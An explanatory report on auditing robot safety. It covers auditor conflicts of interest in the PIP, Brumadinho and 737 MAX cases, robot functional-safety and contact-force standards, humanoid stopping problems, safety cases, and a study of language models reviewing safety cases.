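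The comptroller's report accuses TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary and a German sister company of knowing that the declarations should have been negative, and recommends holding both liable. Its evidence includes staff messages and Vale's replacement of another firm, Tractebel, with TÜV SÜD for the June declaration. The report doesn't address whether the declarations contributed to the collapse. After TÜV SÜD asked for reconsideration, the Controladoria-Geral da União's *Nota Técnica 2449/2024* (2024) again supported liability.

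A Brazilian Senate inquiry found that a Vale employee had altered safety reports before they went to the mining regulator, according to ((o))eco's *CPI de Brumadinho recomenda indiciamento de 14 pessoas por homicídio*. A state inquiry sought the indictment of 11 Vale managers and staff and two TÜV SÜD auditors (Por Dentro de Minas, *CPI conclui que Vale sabia dos riscos e aponta responsáveis*, 2019). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (2022) accused Vale of manipulating safety audits from 2016 onwards.

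TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary disputes most of this. It told the comptroller that its analysis was conservative and that no rule required a factor of 1.3, which was Vale's internal target. It also said that it charged market rates and that companies often change auditors. It had recommended 17 safety measures, which it says Vale failed to carry out.

More than 1,500 claimants are still seeking about €600 million from TÜV SÜD in a Munich court over the Brumadinho dam collapse, according to their lawyers, Pogust Goodhead, in *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026). On 1 December, Nascimento (2026) reported in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* that the engineers who certified the dam would testify there. Munich prosecutors expect to finish their investigation by early 2027, according to the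 Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*. Costa (2026) reported in *Brumadinho* that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice took up requests in June that could void the criminal case there.

If the inquiries are right, this case best fits the argument against auditors paid by the company they audit. TÜV SÜD had enough access and competence to arrive at 1.09, a figure that should have caused concern. Financial and organisational independence seems to have failed, because Vale could replace an auditor and influenced the reports. The loose criterion made this worse, since an auditor has much less to negotiate about when the rules set one clear minimum.

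### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. Most of this work was first-party review under the definitions used for robots.

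The US House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA. It also criticised the conflicts of interest built into delegation, citing a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated employees who responded perceived potential undue pressure. An international panel of aviation authorities had reported signs of such pressure in 2019.

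Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but important FAA staff kept working from an older description. The US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing admitted in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

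The largest problem was access to current information. The government reviewers were financially independent of Boeing, but the system had changed since anyone last described it to them. The delegated employees had better access to the facts but were less independent organisationally. Competence also played a part, since Boeing's assessment assumed pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds.

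### The defence of paid auditors

A certifier's main asset is its reputation, so a large one with thousands of clients has good reason not to risk it for any one of them. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, and they expect reputation to work better in markets with only a few auditors. But they add that recent US history shows even a very concentrated market isn't enough. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the failure of its client Enron, and the risk of such a collapse had not prevented the bad audits. Reputation is an even weaker check on robot auditors, because their reports are often confidential and a rare fault may take years to injure someone.

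Liability gives auditors a more direct reason to be careful, but it is slow. The civil case over Brumadinho began in 2019, and in May 2026 the Munich court had yet to hear the technical evidence. The threat of lawsuits may also make audits narrower as well as better, since an auditor is safest from a negligence claim over things it never agreed to examine.

Accreditation adds some outside supervision and rules on impartiality. Gujarat had comparable safeguards, including the power to strike off dishonest auditors, but these safeguards achieved little because hardly anyone checked the auditors' readings. Accreditors who watch auditors at work should do better, although they see only a sample of audits.

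The shortage of experts outside industry is the hardest objection to answer. Many of the people who can judge a neural network that detects pedestrians learned to do so at a company that builds one. A ban on anyone with industry ties could leave robots in the hands of auditors who are impartial but lack the expertise to assess them. TÜV SÜD's subsidiary made a similar argument in Brazil, where it had both advised Vale and audited its dam. It told the comptroller that separate departments did the two jobs and that such overlaps are common in such a specialised field. The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers for a similar reason. But a shortage of experts is a reason to recruit auditors from industry, not to let the client choose which of them examines its product or drop one whose findings it dislikes.

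### What each remedy would have changed

Random assignment stops the company from choosing its auditor, and pooled fees stop it from controlling the payment. Rotation limits how many years an auditor can keep a client. A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. A rule on abandoned audits would require a company to disclose when it ended an audit early or replaced the auditor. The table also includes the back-checks from Gujarat. Its entries are rough because they are judgements about events that never happened.

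| Remedy | PIP implants | Brumadinho dam | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Little: any notified body had the same narrow duties | Much: Vale could not have picked Tractebel's replacement | Some, if the FAA had chosen the delegated engineers |
| Pooled fees | Little, unless the pool also paid for product tests | Some: Vale could still have offered other contracts | Some: less pressure, but the same missing information |
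| Rotation | Perhaps: a new auditor might have questioned the gel purchases | Little: Vale was already changing auditors | Little |
| Cooling-off periods | Little | Little | Little: the engineers were current employees |
| Disclosure of abandoned audits | None | Much: the regulator could have asked why Tractebel lost the work | None |
| Unannounced back-checks | Much: a laboratory could have identified the gel | Much: a second engineer would have seen the 1.09 | Much, if the checkers had the current design |

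Rotating auditors is less effective than its popularity suggests. Auditors in Gujarat misreported 29% of readings even though they already faced a three-year rotation limit. If the company picks the next auditor, rotation also gives it a regular chance to choose a lenient one without arousing suspicion. Rotation makes more sense when combined with random assignment, though each new auditor must be paid to learn the product.

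A company whose audit is paid for from pooled fees can still buy training, testing or engineering advice from the firm that audits it, so the pool needs a ban on side contracts during the audit and for some time after it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors of AI companies disclose their financial relationships, that staff observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditors and AI companies in either direction, and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. AV STEP, a voluntary programme that NHTSA proposed for driverless vehicles in 2025, would include conflict-of-interest rules for outside assessors.

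Back-checks are the only remedy in the table that would plausibly have helped in all three cases, and they would be cheap for many robots. A regulator or an insurer could buy a warehouse robot on the open market, without telling the maker, and repeat the stopping tests in the audit report. Random assignment is harder while there are so few qualified auditors, because a draw among three firms may well pick the one the maker would have chosen. Disclosing abandoned audits needs no extra experts. When a contract ends early, the auditor would send the regulator a short notice explaining why, and the maker could not use a confidentiality clause to stop it.

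## Robot safety standards with measurable limits

A second laboratory can repeat an auditor's stopping test because the result is a number. Some robot standards set limits for such results, for example on how hard an arm may press against a hand or how often a protective stop may fail. The auditor must first determine which standard applies, which depends as much on the robot's job and workplace as on the machine.

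### Which standard covers which robot

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots in workplaces closed to the public, where the people nearby are working adults. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the robot alone, which counts as partly completed machinery because it has no tool or task yet. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the finished installation, from integration and commissioning to decommissioning. Both editions date from February 2025. The new Part 1 adds cybersecurity requirements and sorts robots into two classes, with a test of maximum force for the weaker class. It also states functional safety requirements more explicitly than the 2011 edition did, as the title of Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* indicates.

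The 2025 edition avoids the term "collaborative robot". ISO explains that only an application can be collaborative, because an arm that is harmless with a foam gripper may be dangerous with a blade. A manufacturer's certificate for a "cobot" therefore leaves the more important part of the safety assessment to the installer.

ISO 13482 covers service robots used in homes and businesses, but not industrial or medical robots. The 2014 edition was still current in June 2026, when ISO listed the final draft of its replacement as awaiting approval. The testing company Intertek already refers to a 2026 edition in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so buyers should check the date on any certificate. An earlier draft of the revision (ISO, 2024) contains no requirements for robots that carry people.

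ISO 3691-4, whose current edition dates from 2023, covers driverless industrial trucks, including forklifts and the low wheeled robots that carry shelves around a warehouse. A separate standard for other industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1, is at the working draft stage. UL 3300 is a North American standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, such as those that bring plates to restaurant tables.

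### From a hazard to a performance level

All of these standards rely on functional safety, and the method is much the same for any robot. For example, a light curtain could guard the parcel gap in the fence around the parcel-sorting arm. A light curtain is a row of light beams, and breaking any of them should stop the arm.

The arm could strike the head of a worker who leans through the gap. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related controls on machinery, bases its estimate of the risk on whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard rarely or often, and whether they could avoid it. A blow to the head is serious, and workers lean in several times an hour. The required performance level, on a scale from a to e, is therefore d if the arm moves slowly enough to dodge and e if it doesn't.

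Two competent auditors can disagree about whether a worker could dodge the robot arm, and the exact-looking results that follow depend on that judgment. ISO 10218 reduces this problem by setting requirements for many common safety functions itself.

The designer then builds the stop and calculates how often it would fail dangerously, meaning it would not work when needed. The calculation uses data on how long each part lasts, how many faults the system can detect by itself, and whether a single cause could disable both duplicate channels.

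*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the figures for a standard Siemens emergency stop. The button and its wiring contribute 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety controller contributes 5.0, and the two heavy-duty switches that cut the power contribute 1.45. The total of about 7.35 per billion hours is well within level e.

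The auditor first checks the calculation against the parts' data sheets. The auditor then creates faults on purpose, for example by disconnecting a sensor wire or bridging the two channels, and checks that the arm still stops or cannot start. The auditor also measures the stopping time, because an arm that stops reliably but too slowly can still hit someone.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4 instead of letters. For functions that must always be ready, it also defines these levels by hourly failure rate, so the SIL and letter scales roughly match. The last column of the table shows what each band would mean for 1,000 robots, each with one protective stop and running 4,000 hours a year, for a total of 4 million hours.

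| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL | Failures a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | None | 40 to 400 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 12 to 40 |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 1 | 4 to 12 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 2 | 0.4 to 4 |
| e | Below 1 in 10 million | 3 | Below 0.4 |

Level d is common in robotics. Agility Robotics says the safety controller in its humanoid robot, Digit, has this rating, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

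### Why a failure is not yet an injury

An auditor should ask about routine checks as well as the performance level, because a failed stop can hurt someone only if it is needed before the fault is found. As an invented example, suppose the fleet has four dangerous failures a year, which puts it at the worst end of level d. Staff test every robot's stop at the start of each eight-hour shift, so a fault lasts four hours on average. If someone steps into a given robot's path once every 200 hours, there is about a 2% chance that someone will do so while its stop is broken. The whole fleet would then have one such encounter roughly every twelve years, and the person might still jump clear. If nobody tested the stops, each fault would last until somebody needed the stop, and there would be about four encounters a year.

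People can also get hurt when every component works as specified, for example if the installer mounts the light curtain too high and a worker ducks under it. The hourly failure rate doesn't include this kind of mistake or software errors. Software errors don't occur at random, so the standards try to prevent them with rules for how engineers write and test safety software.

The rates are predicted from component data, and hardly any robot company has enough operating hours to confirm them. Showing with 95% confidence that a stop fails less than once in a million hours takes about three million hours without a failure. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if no stop had failed in that time, this would only show a failure rate below about one in 22,000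 hours, which is level a.

### Measuring how hard a robot presses

Some robot arms work without a fence and limit their force to avoid injuring anyone they touch. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm, describes two kinds of contact under ISO 10218-2. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps a body part, such as a hand against a table. In transient contact, it pushes a body part that is free to move. The standard limits both force and pressure. Force usually matters more for broad or padded surfaces, and pressure for sharp edges.

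The tester first identifies where in the robot's program contact is plausible and which body part the robot would touch. The measuring device is a force sensor behind a spring and a rubber pad. The spring imitates the stiffness of the body part, so a chest needs a softer spring than a hand, and the pad imitates flesh. A pressure-sensitive film shows where the load concentrates. The tester fixes the device in the robot's path, runs the program at working speed and records the force over time. The peak in the first half-second counts as transient contact, and any force remaining after that counts as clamping.

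Most of the requirements on contact come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that ISO has since incorporated into ISO 10218-2. For a hand, the specification allowed 140 newtons of force for clamping and 280 newtons for a push. Its pressure limits for different parts of the hand ranged from about 190 to 300 newtons per square centimetre. A gripper that clamps a finger with 100 newtons meets the force limit, but if it presses through a metal edge with an area of a quarter of a square centimetre, the pressure is 400 newtons per square centimetre, which exceeds the limit for every part of the hand.

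The pressure limits come from experiments on when healthy adults begin to feel pain, so they are stricter than limits based on injury would be. They may still be wrong for children or frail people, whom ISO 10218 doesn't cover. A passing result applies only to the gripper, workpiece, path and speed in the test. If the factory replaces a rubber gripper with a steel one, someone has to measure again.

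### A machine that falls when it loses power

The Siemens emergency stop reaches level e because cutting the power is simple and makes most machines safe. But a balancing robot is safe only while its software keeps it upright, so a walking humanoid falls over when its power is cut. Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, use the term "fail-passive gap" for the mismatch between such robots and the usual standards, which assume that a machine without power is safe.

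EN 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, an earlier version of Digit relied on a safety controller outside the robot and would fall if it lost communication with that controller. The company later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. This stop still ends by cutting the power, so it prevents a fall only if the robot first gets into a position it can hold without power.

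Claims Journal reports that Agility's latest model, Digit 5, can sit down when a person comes near. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees. The robot has a shorter distance to fall from that position.

Ding and colleagues built a test cell to find out where certification fails. A Unitree G1 humanoid moved small cubes along a conveyor in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side. The curtain and safety controller were certified parts whose failure rates an auditor could calculate by the usual method. An ordinary emergency stop then cuts the power with two switches, but stopping the humanoid depended on a wireless message and the maker's balancing software. Nobody has established a failure rate for that software.

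In one test, the team interrupted communication in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials. With so few trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 22% per stop, at 95% confidence. The paper claims no performance level for the whole system.

The system's stopping time is also a problem. ISO 13855 sets the minimum distance between a light curtain and the hazard as *S* = *K* × *T* + *C*. *K* is a person's approach speed, which the standard fixes at 1.6 metres per second for walking, *T* is the time the whole system needs to stop, and *C* allows for how far a hand can get through the beams before the curtain reacts. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case stopping time at about 1.1 seconds, most of which the robot itself takes to halt. *K* × *T* alone is then about 1.76 metres, which is more than the cell's shorter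 side. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, which adds to the distance.

An abrupt halt can make a walking robot fall, so a faster stop isn't necessarily safer. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish its step before it can stand still. An auditor therefore has to test the stop at the worst moment of the stride. For a fixed arm, the worst case is carrying a heavy load at full speed and full reach, which is much easier to set up and repeat.

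*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot's state as stoppable if a fixed fallback program would, with at least a chosen probability, bring the robot to a stable standing position within a time limit and without a fall or a forbidden collision. The researchers replayed the robot's recorded states in simulation, ran the fallback from each one and trained a neural network on the results. They concentrated on states near the boundary between stoppable and unstoppable, since ordinary walking produces few failures to learn from. The network monitors the real robot and triggers the fallback as soon as the estimated probability of a safe stop drops below the chosen level.

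This could prevent falls, but it is far from meeting a performance level. If a robot needs to stop once an hour and 99% of stops succeed, it will average one failed stop per 100 hours, a failure rate 10,000 times the upper limit for level d. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, accept that a method learned from data doesn't by itself produce the failure rate that certification needs. The monitor also covers only a known task in a known environment.

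### Waiting for ISO 25785-1

Existing standards did not fully cover balancing robots. According to the proposal for a new standard, which BSI published, ISO 3691-4 excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industry. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO's record of the project. By June 2026, ISO had moved it to a committee draft, on which committee experts comment before a wider vote. A European adoption project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

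Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) reports that humanoid standards were still in development in December 2026 and cites a forecast of more than 50,000 humanoids shipped this year. The draft standard wouldn't cover all of them, because it applies only where the public is excluded or has restricted access, and it leaves out hazards from severe conditions such as freezers. A second part on integrating the robots into workplaces is planned, so an auditor will need more than the draft to assess a finished site.

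China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. At that speed, the robot in the Siemens cell would travel roughly half a metre in its worst-case stopping time. Many of the other figures measure ability, such as a 90% success rate when gripping rigid objects with one arm. An auditor can check that easily, but dropping one object in ten may be acceptable with cardboard but not with glass. One of the drafters described the figures as a minimum for performance.

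In the meantime, assessors can certify the barriers, gates and light curtains that keep people away from a humanoid, since ordinary machinery standards cover them. If nobody can reach the robot, its falls mainly endanger itself and the goods. Agility has kept its deployed robots behind barriers for this reason. In ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?*, the company's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said that no humanoid was certified to work outside a protected area. Digit 5 is supposed to change that, although Claims Journal describes it as *designed* to work near people, which is a weaker claim than certification. Claims Journal also notes that legged humanoids are less predictable near people than similar wheeled machines.

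Assessors can also borrow the parts of existing standards that fit, such as the rules on sharp edges, electric shock and contact force. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* mentions an on-site audit of Digit for mechanical, shock and interaction hazards, and says the robot's design meets widely known standards to satisfy the General Duty Clause of US workplace safety law. That clause requires employers to remove recognised serious hazards but contains no numerical limits. A buyer would need to know which standards the auditor borrowed and which hazards had no standard, and the first hazard to ask about is the fall hazard.

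### What a certified part shows

Robot makers often advertise certified components. In June 2026, for example, *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, 2026) reported on a certified sensor that uses sound to detect people and objects in three dimensions. Such a certificate can show that a sensor detects specified objects within a specified range and how often it is likely to fail without warning. This saves auditors a lot of work, since few could test a sensor's internals themselves.

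A part's safety rating shows much less about the robot than about the part, partly because failure rates add up. Suppose a sensor fails dangerously 0.3 times per million hours, the controller 0.1 times and the brakes 0.8 times. Each part is within level d, but together they fail 1.2 times per million hours, so the stop function as a whole reaches only level c. The maker may also have mounted the sensor where the robot's load blocks its view, or allowed too little distance for braking. On a humanoid, an excellent sensor can send its warning to balancing software whose failure rate is unknown.

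The organisation behind a certificate or inspection also matters. NVIDIA sells the computer and safety software that Agility is building into its human detection system, and it also runs an inspection laboratory that Agility is joining. The laboratory's engineers may well understand the system better than any outsider, but their inspection of NVIDIA's computer is a first-party check, even if their inspection of Agility's own components, such as the robot's legs, counts as third-party.

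### A certified layer around uncertified AI

Nobody knows how to calculate a failure rate for a large neural network that plans a robot's movements, so the usual remedy is a separate safety layer. A small safety controller with its own sensors checks the robot's speed, position and distance from people, and stops the robot if any of them passes a fixed limit. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) argues for this separation, and Generative Bionics and Agility both describe versions of it for their humanoids.

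This design appeals to auditors because they can assess the layer thoroughly and assume the AI might command anything. The maker can then update the AI every week without invalidating the certificate, provided the update can't change the layer or its limits. Ding and colleagues took the same approach in their cell. Their robot also had a laser scanner that stopped it in front of obstacles, but they did not rely on it in the safety argument because nobody had established how reliable it was.

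On a wheeled robot, the safety layer can cut the power regardless of the AI's commands. A walking humanoid needs power to balance, so its safety layer has to rely on the balancing software to stop the robot, even though that software is part of the system the layer is supposed to guard against. Unless the balancing software gets its own certification or the robot can reach a position it can hold without power, the safety layer is only as reliable as that software.

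Developers are also starting to use AI in the separate safety layer itself. Digit 5 uses it to detect people, because a simple scanner can detect an obstacle but can't reliably distinguish a person from a pallet. Agility is helping to write ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for the use of AI in safety functions. The company wants makers to measure how often such models fail and to keep monitoring them in service. Both measures are sensible, but auditors must then judge training data and test conditions again, which the separate layer was meant to avoid.

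Even a perfect layer would miss some harmful mistakes. For example, a robot could move slowly and keep well away from everyone while stacking a 20-kilogram box on the edge of a high shelf, and the box could fall on a worker an hour later. Or the robot could put a bottle of acid in the place reserved for cleaning fluid. Its speed, force and distance from people would all be within limits, so the layer would not stop it. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, makes the related point that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something went wrong earlier in its decisions. He draws on an executive at iMerit, a company that sells data services to AI developers and so benefits if robot makers agree.

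The layer is still worth having despite this objection, because it addresses the serious danger of being struck or crushed by a robot. Makers can also turn some task errors into measurable limits. A scale and a position sensor could stop the robot from leaving a heavy box near the edge, and a scanner could check the label on a bottle. But someone has to think of each mistake in advance, and a general-purpose robot can make more kinds of mistakes than anyone will list. For the rest, the maker needs a safety case, which is an argument from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

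## Standards that require a safety case

UL 4600, the first standard dedicated to fully driverless vehicles, sets rules for how a company explains that its vehicle is safe but doesn't prescribe the technology. "We're standardizing the safety case," Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The committee took this approach because a numerical limit requires engineers to know in advance what to measure. They can't calculate a failure rate for a neural network that has learned to recognise cars, and no test programme can cover every situation on a street. In 2020, developers of driverless vehicles also hadn't settled on the same sensors.

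Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces safety cases to the fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor in 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Railways, aviation and medicine later adopted them, and UN Regulation No. 185 now requires them for driverless vehicles.

### A delivery robot crosses the road

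A safety case contains claims, evidence, arguments for why the evidence supports the claims, and assumptions that the company accepts without proof.

In a hypothetical example, a company wants its delivery robot to cross streets without traffic lights. The main claim of its safety case is that the robot, running software version 4.2, is acceptably safe when crossing two-lane streets with a 50 km/h limit in dry daylight. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends this much detail in a main claim, along with a criterion for acceptable risk. The company's criterion is that, when a car is coming, the robot may drive out in front of it at most once in a million times.

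Two narrower claims support the main one:

- The robot notices approaching cars. It has a camera and a radar, and it waits at the kerb if either detects a car within 100 metres. In 20,000 tests with a car approaching, the camera missed 10 cars and the radar missed 4.
- The robot has time to cross. It needs at most six seconds to set off and clear the road, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 83 metres in that time.

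The safety case multiplies the two sensors' miss rates to estimate how often a robot will fail to notice a car. The camera misses one car in 2,000 and the radar one in 5,000, so both should miss the same car once in 10 million times, which is ten times better than the criterion. The case also states one assumption, that staff will bring the robots in when it rains.

Many companies draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with rectangles for claims, parallelograms for arguments and circles for evidence. The diagram makes a missing link easy to spot. But GSN offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out, so a diagram with no missing links can still contain a poor argument.

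### What each standard asks of an assessor

| Document | Current edition | What the assessor checks | A question about the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 | 2022 | The case has the required parts, and they connect | Which claim do the radar tests support? |
| UL 4600 | 2023 | The case covers the standard's topics, and its claims trace to evidence | Has the company considered fire engines? |
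| AVSC best practice | 2025 | The arguments are credible and well supported | Are 20,000 tests enough? |
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | The vehicle stays safe when its electronics fail | What happens if the radar cable breaks? |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | The vehicle is safe when nothing has failed | What if low sun dazzles the camera? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | The AI's training data, testing and monitoring are adequate | Do the training images include motorcycles? |
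| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | The automated vehicle as a whole is safe, from design to operation | What does the robot do if it gets stuck halfway? |

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 applies to any kind of system. It sets minimum requirements for a case's structure and contents, but a case can meet them and still be unconvincing.

UL 4600 covers the content of a safety case in much more detail. Each clause lists topics for the company to consider, called prompts, which are graded from mandatory to recommended. They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. A company can skip prompts that don't matter for its vehicle. The first edition's prompts were written for light road vehicles and were not specifically meant to cover other machines, according to UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020). The third edition added trucks, according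 to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), but a delivery robot's maker would still have to identify hazards such as loose dogs and children trying to ride the robot on its own. The committee met in April 2026 to discuss further proposals, including an annex with an example safety case, according to a meeting notice, CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

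*AVSC Best Practice for Assessment of Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles* (SAE International, 2025) is a 21-page guide for people who review safety cases, written by the AVSC, an industry consortium under the engineering society SAE. It is meant to help reviewers find gaps and evaluate uncertainties, and TÜV SÜD used it in the Waymo audit. *Assessing a Safety Case*, a Waymo-led paper by Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2025), offers a more detailed scoring method, mainly for a company's internal use. It scores each claim on whether the company has specified a suitable process and, separately, on whether staff applied it. If the robot company's rules require an investigation of every missed car, the company earns the first score for those rules and would earn the second for fourteen finished investigation reports.

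ISO 26262 defines a safety case as an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence from development satisfies them, according to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023). The standard grades hazards from A to D, with D the most serious. For grade D, the assessor must be independent of the development department in management, resources and authority over release, but can work for the same company.

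ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though every component is working as designed, such as a camera dazzled by the sun, which ISO 26262 doesn't count as a failure. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The assessor then judges whether the remaining risk from known and unknown hazardous situations is low enough for release. ISO/PAS 8800 adds an argument specifically for the AI, which covers whether the training data match the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

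According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 together are insufficient for vehicles that drive without constant human supervision, and UL 4600 and ISO 5083 complement them. The three ISO documents were written for road vehicles, so the maker of a pavement robot can use their methods but probably can't claim full conformity.

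### How a review proceeds

The assessor first checks the scope by comparing the robot described in the safety case with the robot on the street. The claim covers version 4.2, but the 20,000 tests used version 4.1, so the company must either repeat some of the tests or show that the update didn't make the robot worse at detecting cars.

Next, the assessor traces each claim down to its evidence and looks for claims with no support, evidence with no purpose and circular arguments. The six-second crossing time rests on a log of 500 crossings, the slowest of which took 5.8 seconds, so the evidence supports that figure. Real cases take far longer to trace. One for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*. They warn that the effort of finding the argument can lead reviewers to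 check little more than the presentation.

The assessor then looks for unstated assumptions. The argument about crossing time works only if drivers keep close to the speed limit. A car 100 metres away reaches the robot in six seconds at 60 km/h, but at 70 km/h it takes only 5.1 seconds, and the robot may still be in the road. The assessor asks the town for its speed survey and learns that one car in a hundred exceeds 60 km/h on these streets. Hawkins notes that independent reviewers are especially useful for finding counter-evidence elsewhere. A developer who has spent two years on the radar may not have thought to ask the town.

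Next, the assessor samples the evidence by opening the recordings of all four cars that the radar missed and checking what the camera saw. In two of the four, the camera also missed the car because a parked van hid it from both sensors. The camera and radar teams had each counted their own misses correctly, but nobody had compared the two lists.

The multiplication is valid only if the two sensors miss cars independently. In two of the 20,000 test approaches, both missed the same car. That rate, one in 10,000, is a thousand times the rate in the safety case and a hundred times the company's limit. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence this way without checking for common causes. A random sample of 60 of the 20,000 recordings would have had only a 0.6% chance of including either miss.

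Hawkins distinguishes rebuttal, which is evidence that a claim is false, from undercutting, which is evidence that the reasoning doesn't support the claim. The speeding cars are a rebuttal of the claim that the robot has time to cross, while the parked van undercuts the multiplication. With undercutting alone, the robot could still be safe for some other reason, but the same recordings also show a miss rate well above the limit.

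Finally, the assessor records each gap, the claims it affects and what would close it. The company could program the robot to cross only where it has a clear view, and keep it off streets with fast traffic. It can't just run more tests because, as with protective stops, directly showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million approaches without a joint miss, which is why the company wanted to multiply miss rates.

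Assessors' methods are much less uniform for safety cases than for a stopping test. In *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Wagner (2026) calls systematic approaches to evaluating safety cases underdeveloped and proposes comparing a company's argument with published cases that other experts have already reviewed. This should help reveal missing topics, but it would help less with the parked van, which only the test recordings could reveal.

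### Language models as reviewers

A 500-page safety case with 400 attachments is an obvious candidate for review by a language model. Yu and colleagues had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review four published safety cases, including one for a medical infusion pump and one for part of Baidu's driverless car software. Each review applied one of four criteria: whether the reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is correct, whether it is complete and unambiguous, and whether it is convincing. They used three styles of prompt and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

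One of the researchers then scored every review for informativeness, factual coherence and usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an average of 1.95 when its prompt included step-by-step instructions and a worked example. GPT-4o averaged 3.59 with a basic prompt. But these averages overstate how well the models did, because the informativeness scores improve them. When DeepSeek-R1 had to criticise the argument itself, its best usefulness score with any prompt was only 2.7.

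All four models sometimes reported problems that did not exist or missed unfinished parts of a case. In the infusion pump case, two different claims had the same label, and Gemini reported that both lacked evidence when only one did. The models' ratings of how good the cases were also differed, with agreement ranging from -0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The experiment couldn't measure what share of the real flaws the models found, because nobody had a list of those flaws. The models were also given only the text of each case, not its supporting documents. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

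Human reviewers are not a fully reliable standard for judging challenges to a safety case. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, used 171 challenges that a language model had written against two safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two human reviewers had scored how well each challenge described what was wrong, where and why. Their agreement ranged from -0.02 to 0.44 on a similar scale. For the "why" of the cruise control challenges, their scores matched on 42 of 75, about what would be expected by chance given how often both awarded full marks.

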